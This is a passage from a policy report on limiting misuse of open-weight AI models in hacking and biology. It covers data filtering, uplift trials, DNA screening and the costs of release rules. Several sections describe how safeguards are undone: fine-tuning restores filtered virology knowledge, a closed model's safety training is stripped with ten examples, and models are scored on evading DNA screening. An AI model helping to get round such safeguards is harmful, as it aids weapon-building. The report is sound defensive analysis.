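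Illegal resellers may be a better target, because they need customers, a way to take payment and a steady supply of accounts. Shutting them down would make closed models harder to abuse. But some of their customers would switch to open models, and they would lose less by doing so now than in 2025, when the gap between open and closed models was wider. Lawfare similarly argues against relying on restricted access to closed models, because freely available models are already very useful for organising attacks.

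### What a gap of some months lets defenders fix

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, and this is the most direct case of safeguards and release rules giving other defences more time. In four to seven months, a software company can use a restricted model to search its main products for vulnerabilities, then write and release fixes. A well-run organisation can find its forgotten accounts, take old systems off the internet and set up automatic responses to attacks.

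The early-access period is probably too short to replace equipment whose maker no longer supplies updates, or to rewrite old software that nobody fully understands. Some small organisations have no security staff and won't use the time unless their suppliers do the work for them. Early access therefore helps most when it goes to the companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software, because one fix from them can protect millions of users who only have to accept an update.

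A longer gap would help with the slower work. Delaying the release of the most capable open models could lengthen it, but only if the leading Chinese and American developers all waited. Filtering as mild as Moonshot's would add very little time, judging by K3.1 Pro's results.

Defenders also have to repeat the work as models improve. A network a company has checked with Mythos 5 may still contain weaknesses that GPT-6 Astra can find. Martin reports that the NCSC expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If the usual lag holds, they will probably do so in the first half of the year. AISI built Zero Energy with stronger security than its earlier ranges, so some organisations that already follow the standard advice are among those with the most to do before then.

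## Which measures matter most against biological misuse?

The case for removing a dangerous ability from a model is stronger in biology than in hacking or sexual imagery. The knowledge most useful for a weapon is a small part of the subject, and in *Deep Ignorance* filtering it out barely changed the models' scores on ordinary biology. Few people need that knowledge for legitimate work. The virologists who do are much easier to identify than the millions of people who write software, so a developer could offer them a fuller model through a closed service. A single successful attack could also kill a very large number of people, so making one even slightly less likely matters a lot.

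Attackers would also struggle to notice what a filtered model gets wrong. An error in a biological plan may not show up until after weeks of laboratory work, and even then it can be hard to distinguish from a mistake in carrying out the plan. By contrast, people can see at a glance whether a model makes convincing sexual images, and a hacker can test an exploit by running it.

Many open-weight models still have this knowledge, though. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them, including Beam, on several tests from the non-profit SecureBio. On questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, every model scored between 48% and 61%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The highest score was Beam's, whose training data Reflection had filtered for personal data and sexual material. The company plans filters for individual harms in future. Ten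 of the 13 models refused at most 36% of the high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should decline.

Removing the knowledge from the next leading model would therefore leave at least a dozen others that have it. Removing it would still help if the new model would otherwise be much more useful to an attacker than the existing ones, which depends on what people can do with a model's answers.

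### What models add to written work

Uplift trials test this by comparing people who are given a model with people who aren't. The most useful trials let the comparison group search the internet, since anyone can already look up published biology.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard problems from eight sets of biosecurity-related questions and computer tasks. Ten had no science background and answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had a scientific background and could program, and most did one long computer task. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted.

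The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so a more skilled user could probably have achieved better results with them. The main models were closed models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite their safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses.

Experts also benefit from AI. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic had 33 biologists with PhDs write plans for a biological catastrophe. Those with AI got 64% of the points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

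Reflection's trial is the only one of the three that focused on open-weight models, and it is also the weakest. Reflection gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with K3, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the K3 users scored zero. The trial had no group without AI and was too small to detect anything except a very large effect, so it can't support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help.

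One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, which is reasonable when comparing averages. But the danger here comes from the rare person who succeeds, so the outlier may be the most important result in the trial. That person might have done just as well with a search engine. The trial had no internet-only group, which would have given some idea of whether that was so.

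### What happens in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical work is less alarming. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked in a laboratory without human guidance, on harmless tasks that stand in for producing a virus. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, and those assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

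Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. AI did seem to help people get further before they failed, since a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

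The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 19% of one group and 40% of the other would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Judging by the participants' records, AI may have helped so little partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials and novices couldn't easily tell. Four in ten of those with AI also never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

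| Trial | Participants | Work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written questions, computer tasks | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Anthropic | 33 biologists with PhDs | Written plans | Internet only | 64% of points with AI, 37% without |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Written plans | Another open model | Average of 6.6 with Kimi K3, 0.4 with Beam |
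| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

None of the trials with novices used a model stripped of refusals or retrained on biology. The trial by Hong and colleagues came closest, because the companies switched off the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. It is therefore a fair guide to an unguarded open model of mid-2025 ability, but today's best open models are far more capable. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

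### Who would a filtered model stop?

For complete novices, a lack of hands-on skill seems to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of information. Filtering removes only information, so at present it may do little to change what a novice can achieve in a laboratory.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a forum post about the laboratory trial, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. But experts can find and read the papers themselves, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts missing from their training data when someone supplied them in a prompt.

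Filtering probably most hinders people who can work in a laboratory but don't know this particular subject or which papers matter. None of these trials tested that group in a laboratory. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting new trial designs for experts now and ideally running laboratory trials every six months. It identifies a shortage of skilled staff, rather than cost, as the main barrier.

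### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Biological sequence models are a separate problem. They learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and scientists use them to predict what a sequence does or to design new ones. They could help experts do things that nobody could do before, though they don't explain anything to novices.

The developers of Evo 2, the large open-weight DNA model, filtered its training data to exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes humans, other animals and plants). *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this safeguard on a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the excluded kind of data quickly restored some of the model's ability to predict viral sequences. Some relevant information could also be read from the model's internal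 activity without fine-tuning. These results suggest that the filter is a weak barrier, though the tests measure prediction and don't show that the model could help anyone make a weapon.

Filtering works less well here than in language models for two likely reasons. Viral genomes are a niche subject and share many features with the rest of biology, so a model trained without them has little left to learn. The missing data is also much easier to find than good training text for a language model, because public databases hold tidy, labelled viral genomes.

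Few other developers have tried even this much. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguard. Many of these tools are probably harmless, so the figure overstates the gap, but even a perfect safeguard on Evo 2 would cover only a small part of the field.

Until recently, people needed specialist skills to use biological design tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly do some design work on their own, so more people could use the tools and experts can test many more designs. Filtering virology out of a language model's training data might not prevent this, since running a design tool is partly a programming job.

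### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers routinely order custom DNA from companies, which can screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. This screening doesn't depend on which AI model, if any, the customer used. FAS's *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) names controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against someone making a harmful agent from scratch, but says governments lack the capacity to enforce them properly.

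In the United States, DNA screening was voluntary until the White House issued a policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

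The policy doesn't cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that serves both federal and private customers may screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This gap is serious because an attacker is unlikely to be federally funded.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, quotes experts who welcome the policy but point out other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks some key wording is vague and that the minimum length leaves room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for DNA printers apply only to new machines, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the standards agency NIST will have enough money for its job of writing the standards and testing the screening systems.

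Nobody seems to have a reliable current figure for how much of the market screens its orders. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that a bad actor shouldn't be able to find out which suppliers would let an order through.

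A rough calculation shows why that secrecy matters. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those catch a dangerous one. Someone who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). Someone who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them and won't be caught. A single supplier that doesn't screen can therefore be enough to defeat the system, as can a single AI model without safeguards.

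### How well does screening work?

Tests of screening software have gone better than tests of suppliers. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a test of four programs on dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned to look different. The programs had recently been updated to detect such proteins. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the minimum length in the new US policy, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

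Good screening software helps only if the supplier uses it properly. Esvelt and colleagues reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped disguised orders that they should have stopped. To address this weakness, the new policy has NIST test suppliers as well as their software, instead of letting suppliers vouch for themselves.

AI models may also get better at evading screening. Reflection tested this on a computer with ten sequences, without placing real orders. Kimi K3 scored highest of the 13 open models, averaging 46% of the available points, and Beam scored 28%. These scores are only a rough warning, because other AI models did the grading and real suppliers may use better screening software.

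Watermarks could make some AI-generated designs easier to recognise. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, an early version of a watermark that Google DeepMind developed for AI-designed proteins. The watermark could help suppliers sort legitimate orders from suspicious ones, but people who run an open-weight design tool themselves could presumably leave it out.

### The law in the United States, the EU and Britain

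The new US policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a later president can revise it. A law could close the gap for private buyers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, and would set up audits and tests in which people pose as attackers.

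Mandatory synthesis screening has unusually broad support. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for it in a June 2026 open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. NTI reports that major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. These companies have a commercial reason to support it because they now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. Congress had not passed the bill or its House counterpart when NTI wrote in mid-November.

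| Place | Who has to screen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers of federally funded researchers | Policy issued, full force in October 2027 |
| United States, under the Cotton bill | All suppliers selling to US customers | Before Congress |
| European Union | Suppliers of synthetic DNA, under the proposed Biotech Act | European Commission proposal from December 2025 |
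| United Kingdom | Nobody, under the 2024 screening guidance | Voluntary |

The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act lists biological weapons among the risks that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should assess, but DNA suppliers in the EU still have no common rule to follow.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the United States could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty by making it a condition of selling to American customers. This seems more realistic for DNA than for open-weight AI models, because a DNA supplier has to ship something to each customer, whereas a developer can give its model to Americans without selling them anything.

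### Controlling data and detecting outbreaks

Controlled access to hazardous data would make filtering harder to undo. Laboratories could keep the most dangerous new results in a secure database and let only vetted researchers use them, as hospitals do with patient records. Developers couldn't train on the data by accident, and attackers would have trouble finding it to fine-tune a model or include in a prompt. The failure of Evo 2's filter is a good argument for such controls, because leaving data out of a model achieves little if anyone can download it elsewhere.

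Nobody can withdraw biological data that people have already copied, just as a developer can't recall published weights. Access controls can protect only future data, and they would slow some vaccine research. They make most sense for a narrow set of results especially useful for causing harm. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the governance of biological data as a form of prevention, alongside the governance of AI tools and DNA screening.

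Disease surveillance works much later, by spotting an outbreak early enough to contain it. It works whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate, and whichever model anyone used, so it is valuable even if every AI safeguard fails. It would also save lives in a world without bioterrorism. Its weakness is that people are already ill by the time it helps. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues examine how existing monitoring systems failed during COVID-19. Detection also has to be followed by a response, which is why Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

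### Does weak screening make model safeguards more valuable?

These measures hinder an attacker at different points, and each depends on a different group of people to carry it out.

| Step towards harm | Measure | Main weakness now |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the knowledge | Filtering language models, controlling data | Many capable models still have the knowledge |
| Designing something new | Safeguards in sequence models | Few models have any |
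| Getting the material | Screening DNA orders | No general duty to screen private buyers' orders |
| Doing the laboratory work | Mostly the difficulty of the work itself | Better AI help may reduce it |
| Spreading disease | Surveillance, vaccines, hospital preparedness | Starts only after people fall ill |

Because an attacker usually has to get through several of these steps, the value of one measure depends on the others. In simplified form:

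successful attacks = attempts × (1 − m) × (1 − d) × r

Here m is the share of attempts that model safeguards prevent, after allowing for people who switch to another model, d is the share of the remaining attempts that DNA screening stops, and r is the chance that everything else goes right for the attacker. Suppose 100 people try and a safeguard prevents half of the attempts. These numbers are invented and far too high, but they illustrate the pattern.

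| Share stopped by screening | Attempts left without the safeguard | Attempts left with it | Prevented by the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Weak screening therefore makes a model safeguard more valuable, because more of the people the safeguard stops would otherwise have succeeded. Likewise, better screening prevents more harm when model safeguards prevent very little, as is probably the case while so many capable models contain the relevant knowledge.

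The formula assumes that the two measures work independently. If a model can help people evade screening, removing that ability also helps keep screening effective, so the two measures become complements. Model safeguards also matter more against people who don't need to order DNA, whom screening doesn't affect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both approaches as priorities, along with better uplift studies.

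Universal screening looks like a better use of additional effort than improved filtering. It applies to the users of every model, including those already public, and it has industry support and a bill ready to amend. A better filter helps only with models not yet released, and only if most developers adopt it. But even the partial American screening policy won't be in full force until October 2027. At Moonshot's recent pace, several more generations of open models will come out before then, and filtering those would do the most good while screening is still weak.

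## What does each approach cost?

Filtering the training data for the next few generations of open models would add little to their developers' computing costs. The larger drawback is that the models would lack some useful knowledge. Release rules can cause a much greater loss because they can keep a whole model from researchers and companies, but there is little evidence on the size of that loss. Much of the burden of defences outside the model falls on people who neither built the model nor misused it.

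### Harmless text and neighbouring subjects

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8 to 9% of the training documents, many of them harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues tested it on a set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of the risky ones, but 42% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Adding web pages to the test raised the harmless share to 56%. That share was probably higher still in the real training data, where risky documents are much rarer.

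The classifier also rejected some documents by mistake. A small random sample of its rejections includes a news report on oil prices that mentions the Omicron variant, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting source code. A model loses nothing important without these, but the sample also includes a paper on hepatitis B and an article on combining antibiotics, which doctors and students might need.

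The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a general exam with 57 subjects, from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the weak filter left it at 44.8%. The researchers separately measured performance on harmless biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the hazardous material. Leaving them out makes sense for testing the filter, but people who work in those fields are the most likely to notice what the model is missing.

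Glarou and Jaggi measured the damage to a neighbouring subject more directly, in models meant to lose knowledge of medicine but keep knowledge of biology. The table shows how much each method raised their largest models' error on exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. Error here means how low a probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
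|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Every method damaged biology far more than other non-medical subjects. Suppression was the most precise, damaging medicine about seven times as much as biology, compared with about three times for either kind of filtering. Rathi and Radford found that removing single tokens harms biology less than removing whole documents, for the same loss of medical ability. The table doesn't show that advantage, but its two filters removed different amounts of medical ability, so their results aren't directly comparable.

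Other safeguards also have side effects. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that refusal training can make a model decline harmless questions, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. It proposes putting a marker in front of dangerous sentences during training instead of removing them. That would preserve more of the model's scientific knowledge, but the dangerous knowledge would also stay in the weights, so the method presumably suits closed models better than open ones.

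Strong tamper resistance has so far had the biggest downside. Casper and colleagues report that methods that can withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to do major damage to a model's general knowledge and fluency. In *TamperBench*, for example, TAR cut one model's general-knowledge score by more than half, and few people would choose such a model over an unprotected rival.

### Paying for a filter, and for its mistakes

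Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter didn't work, and may then have to start again. Each full run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 high-end chips, which would cost about $94,000 at the $6 per chip-hour used earlier. The filtering itself would cost under $800 in computing. Kimi K2 needed roughly 95 times as much computation, so repeating its training would cost about $9 million at the same price and efficiency. Developers can reduce the risk of a failed run by testing the filter on small models first, though nobody knows how well the results carry over to large ones.

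A filter also needs labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues relied on the WMDP papers, and they cite an estimate that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A large company can easily afford that for each dangerous subject, but a university may not be able to. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the project's training runs. O'Brien and colleagues say in their shorter article that such costs have historically kept academics and non-profits out of this kind of research.

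Filtering out too much is cheaper to correct. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model did. A hospital could therefore restore at least some of what it needed at almost no cost. This ease of restoring filtered material makes filtering a weaker safeguard, but it also limits the harm from filtering too much, provided that users notice what is missing.

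Outsiders may not notice filtering if the developer hides it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that filtering can suppress any information a developer or government dislikes, and that someone who manipulates public data can influence other companies' models without those companies' knowledge. The paper argues that these uses are possible but doesn't measure how often they occur. Publishing the filter would help outsiders check it, but publishing the removed text as well could help attackers. For that reason, O'Brien and colleagues released their code but withheld the hazardous documents they had removed.

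### False reassurance

A weak safeguard can do harm if it makes a risky release look acceptable. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's exploitation test, but when Moonshot announced the model, AsiaOne's headline was that the company "curbs hacking ability". A reader could easily conclude that K3.1 Pro was less dangerous than K3.

According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on Reuters, Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. Closed models presumably set that limit, so a company could meet this standard and still release a model far better at hacking than any earlier open model. The case shows how a safeguard can mislead the public, but there is no evidence that Moonshot would have kept the weights private without the cuts.

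People usually reply that tampering tests would expose a weak safeguard. Casper and colleagues argue that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good only in ordinary evaluations. Hossain and colleagues have published their toolkit, so developers can no longer say there is no such test.

But somebody has to run such tests before release. The UK AI Security Institute found that K3.1 Pro was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 without tampering with the model, but published this finding about a month after the weights came out. *TamperBench* measures refusals, so it would also be a poor guide to how much virology a filtered model can relearn.

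### What release rules take away

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists research among the main benefits of open weights. Some interpretability work, which studies how a model produces its answers, requires direct access to the weights. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Casper and colleagues also say that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

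Restricting the release of model weights can hinder research on safeguards. Rosati and colleagues could find weaknesses in the *Deep Ignorance* models because O'Brien's team had published the weights. Those models are small and fairly harmless, so a rule aimed only at the most capable models would not cover them. Its main effect on this research would be to prevent outsiders from checking whether results on small models hold for large ones. The tiered access that Özcan and colleagues favour could restore some of that work, but a developer or an official would choose who may criticise the model.

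Restricting open weights could also concentrate power. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, collects figures on who has the hardware. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing), and only 30 have regions with AI chips. China and the United States together have 49 of the 101 regions with AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and China has about 15%.

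These figures show that most countries can't train a leading model, so without open weights they would have to use somebody else's service. That service can be withdrawn, as happened when the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two closed models worldwide. Nobody could have done that to an open-weight model already running in Brasília or Nairobi. Open weights only partly solve the problem, since the largest models need hardware that many countries lack, and a few companies, most of them Chinese, still decide which models to publish.

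*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restriction can even raise risk, because people without a supervised alternative may turn to unmonitored tools or to providers with fewer rules. The evidence is indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These findings show that people evade restrictions, but they don't involve open weights or show that evasion does more harm than the restrictions prevent. The move of CivitAI's banned models to other sites is more direct evidence, but the ban probably still made many of them harder to find.

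The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own fine-tuning service.

Testing rules would burden small developers most. *TamperBench* tried nine kinds of attack with 40 settings each, or 360 runs per model. If every run cost as much as the $200 attack in *Deep Ignorance*, testing one 7-billion-parameter model would cost $72,000, about three-quarters of the cost of training it. For a model like Kimi K2, the same attacks would probably cost no more than a few per cent of the training budget. Most real tests would be shorter, so these estimates are too high, but small developers would still pay proportionally more.

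Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier, partly to spare developers of less capable models, and the EU's computing threshold has a similar effect. Nobody seems to have measured how many small developers these rules have deterred. Poorly targeted rules can also hinder defenders. InternetUA reports that China's draft export controls would restrict tools that automatically find software vulnerabilities. Security teams abroad may want these tools as much as attackers do.

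### Costs outside the model

Platforms that remove harmful models will also remove some harmless ones. Suppose Hugging Face scanned the 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all its downloads, and 100 of them were harmful. A scanner that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 95 harmful repositories and 439 harmless ones. Staff could check 534 cases by hand. Scanning all of the site's roughly 2.9 million repositories would wrongly flag around 29,000, and careful review would become expensive. These error rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever harmful models are rare.

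A mistake by a payment company can do more damage, because a lawful business, such as a pornography site, may lose its income before any court considers the case.

Some defences require monitoring users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that AI chips record large training runs and report regularly to a licensing authority. Any chip that failed to check in would lose performance, and the most capable models would run only on approved hardware. Supporters say the chips could prove compliance without revealing what anyone was working on. But a government that controlled the system could use it against political opponents or foreign rivals, and the paper itself calls for civil liberties safeguards. Older chips would stay outside the system for years, so honest buyers of new ones would carry most of the burden at first.

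Other burdens fall on people who did nothing to create the risk. Volunteers who maintain free software have to fix flaws faster as models find more of them. DNA suppliers have to pay for screening. Under the Take It Down Act, victims often have to find and report intimate images of themselves before a platform must remove them.

### Who pays, and what can be undone

| Choice | Who pays first | How to correct a mistake |
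|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | The developer, and specialists in nearby subjects | Teach the subject back, or retrain |
| Restrict release | Developers, outside researchers, countries without their own models | Repeal the rule and publish the weights |
| Remove models or cut off payments | Uploaders and lawful businesses | Restore the file or the account |
| Strengthen defences | Software maintainers, DNA suppliers, taxpayers | Change or stop the programme |
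| Publish without further measures | Victims of misuse | Publish a safer version, while the old copies remain |

Governments can reverse a rule quickly. The Biden administration issued an export rule on closed model weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. But repeal can't restore the time a security team spent without a useful model, or undo an attack the team might have prevented with it.

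Published weights are different because, as Tse and colleagues note, a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Waiting therefore keeps both options available. In simplified form, a delay is worth it for society if:

p × H > B

Here p is the chance that the delay reveals a good reason not to publish, H is the harm that publishing would then have added, and B is the benefit people lose during the delay. With invented values of 2% for p, $1 billion for H and $10 million for B, waiting saves an expected $20 million and costs $10 million. Estimating p is the hard part because new capabilities can be unpredictable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

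Developers often object that a rival will publish a similar model anyway. If the rival's model would cause 80% of the same harm, H falls to $200 million and the expected saving falls to $4 million. Waiting would not be worthwhile if B stayed at $10 million, but users can also get most of the benefits from the rival's model. If B also falls by 80%, to $2 million, waiting is again the better choice for society.

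## What evidence would change the comparison?

Nobody has good figures for what it costs to undo a safeguard in a large model, or for how many people succeed with another model after one blocks them. These are two of the most important numbers for this comparison, and several feasible studies would help estimate them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people unprotected. This is a reason to start with studies that could produce results before the next few generations of models come out.

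### The cost of undoing a filter in a large model

The earlier cost model depends on k, which describes how quickly circumvention cost rises with model size. The evidence for k comes from models with under two billion parameters. To measure it properly, researchers would train filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at several sizes, then fine-tune each filtered one until it matched its unfiltered twin. Any two sizes give an estimate:

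k = ln(C₂/C₁) ÷ ln(N₂/N₁)

Suppose the cost of the attack, C, is proportional to N^k, where N is the number of parameters. If the attack costs $200 at 7 billion parameters, it would cost $2,000 at 70 billion if k is 1 and $20,000 if k is 2.

If k is near 2, undoing the filter in a 3-trillion-parameter model would cost more than $10,000 for at least three years, even if costs fell at the fastest rate considered earlier. That would be a good reason to spend more on filtering large models. If k is near 1, the protection would last that long only if costs fell through hardware improvements alone, and release rules or outside defences would look better against anyone with money to spend.

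Rathi and Radford, as well as Glarou and Jaggi, have made a start with small models. Training large twins is expensive, but Moonshot already has a pair because it tested a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cyber cuts. If Moonshot shared its exploitation test, outsiders with enough hardware could fine-tune the public version and record how much it costs to match the uncut version's score. This would be only one measurement, and it would cover hacking rather than biology, but the model is nearly 3,000 times the size of the largest one Glarou and Jaggi trained. Several teams should try, since the lowest cost at which any of them succeeds matters more than the average.

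Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models need more thorough filtering. Researchers could test this by putting a known share of the removed documents back into the training data, say one in a thousand or one in a hundred, and training models of different sizes on it. If large models learn the hazardous material from a tiny share, filters have to be almost perfect, and controlling access to the data or the weights looks more attractive. If a large model learns it with none of the documents put back, it may be inferring the knowledge from harmless text, in which case a better filter for hazardous documents wouldn't help.

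### Trials with filtered and unfiltered twins

The uplift trials completed so far compared people with and without AI, or people using two unrelated models. A trial of filtering would compare three groups, all with internet access: one with no model, one with a filtered model, and one with an otherwise identical unfiltered model. All three groups would do harmless laboratory tasks that depend on knowledge the filter had removed.

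| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Only the group with the unfiltered model beats the internet-only group | Filtering, and rules that spread it to more developers |
| Both groups with models do equally well, and better than the internet-only group | DNA screening and control of hazardous data, because users can supply what the filter removed |
| All three groups do about equally well | Neither filtering nor restricting models of that strength, for now |

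The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) discusses how to work out, before an open-weight model is released, who might misuse it. It notes that Anthropic, even after extensive testing, couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A trial with novices provides almost no evidence about how much a model would help such a programme. People with laboratory skills but no knowledge of the subject would probably be the most informative participants.

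They would also make the trial smaller. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that finish the tasks. If 5% of one group and 10% of the other finish, which is plausible for novices, each group needs about 430 people. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 76 or 77 people in each group. If the participants are skilled and 30% of one group and 50% of the other finish, each group needs about 90. These completion rates are invented. Comparing three groups would take somewhat more people.

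The paired models from *Deep Ignorance* are public, but at 6.9 billion parameters they are probably too weak to help much with laboratory work. Anthropic's GRAM method could produce stronger pairs cheaply if it also works in larger models.

### A platform ban with a comparison site

When a site bans deepfake models, downloads from that site fall, but the useful question is whether people make fewer deepfakes overall. Counting deepfakes before and after the ban isn't enough to show its effect, because better tools or a news story could change the number at the same time.

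A difference-in-differences study deals with this by comparing the change at the site that altered its rules with the change at a similar site that didn't. Suppose site A bans models of real people and site B does nothing. Each week, researchers count the sexual deepfakes that each site's users post on public forums. The numbers are invented.

| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
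| Users of site A | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Users of site B | 800 | 960 | +20% |

Without the ban, A's users would presumably have followed the same trend as B's and posted 1,200. The estimated effect is therefore:

(900 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (960 ÷ 800) − 1 = −25%

A before-and-after comparison would have shown a fall of only 10%. But the 25% estimate is also wrong if some of A's users moved to B, because their move lowers A's count and raises B's. If they wrote 80 of the posts now counted at B, then B's own users posted 880, a rise of 10%, and A's users would have posted 1,100 without the ban. They posted 980, including the 80 at B, so the ban reduced their posts by about 11%, less than half the first estimate.

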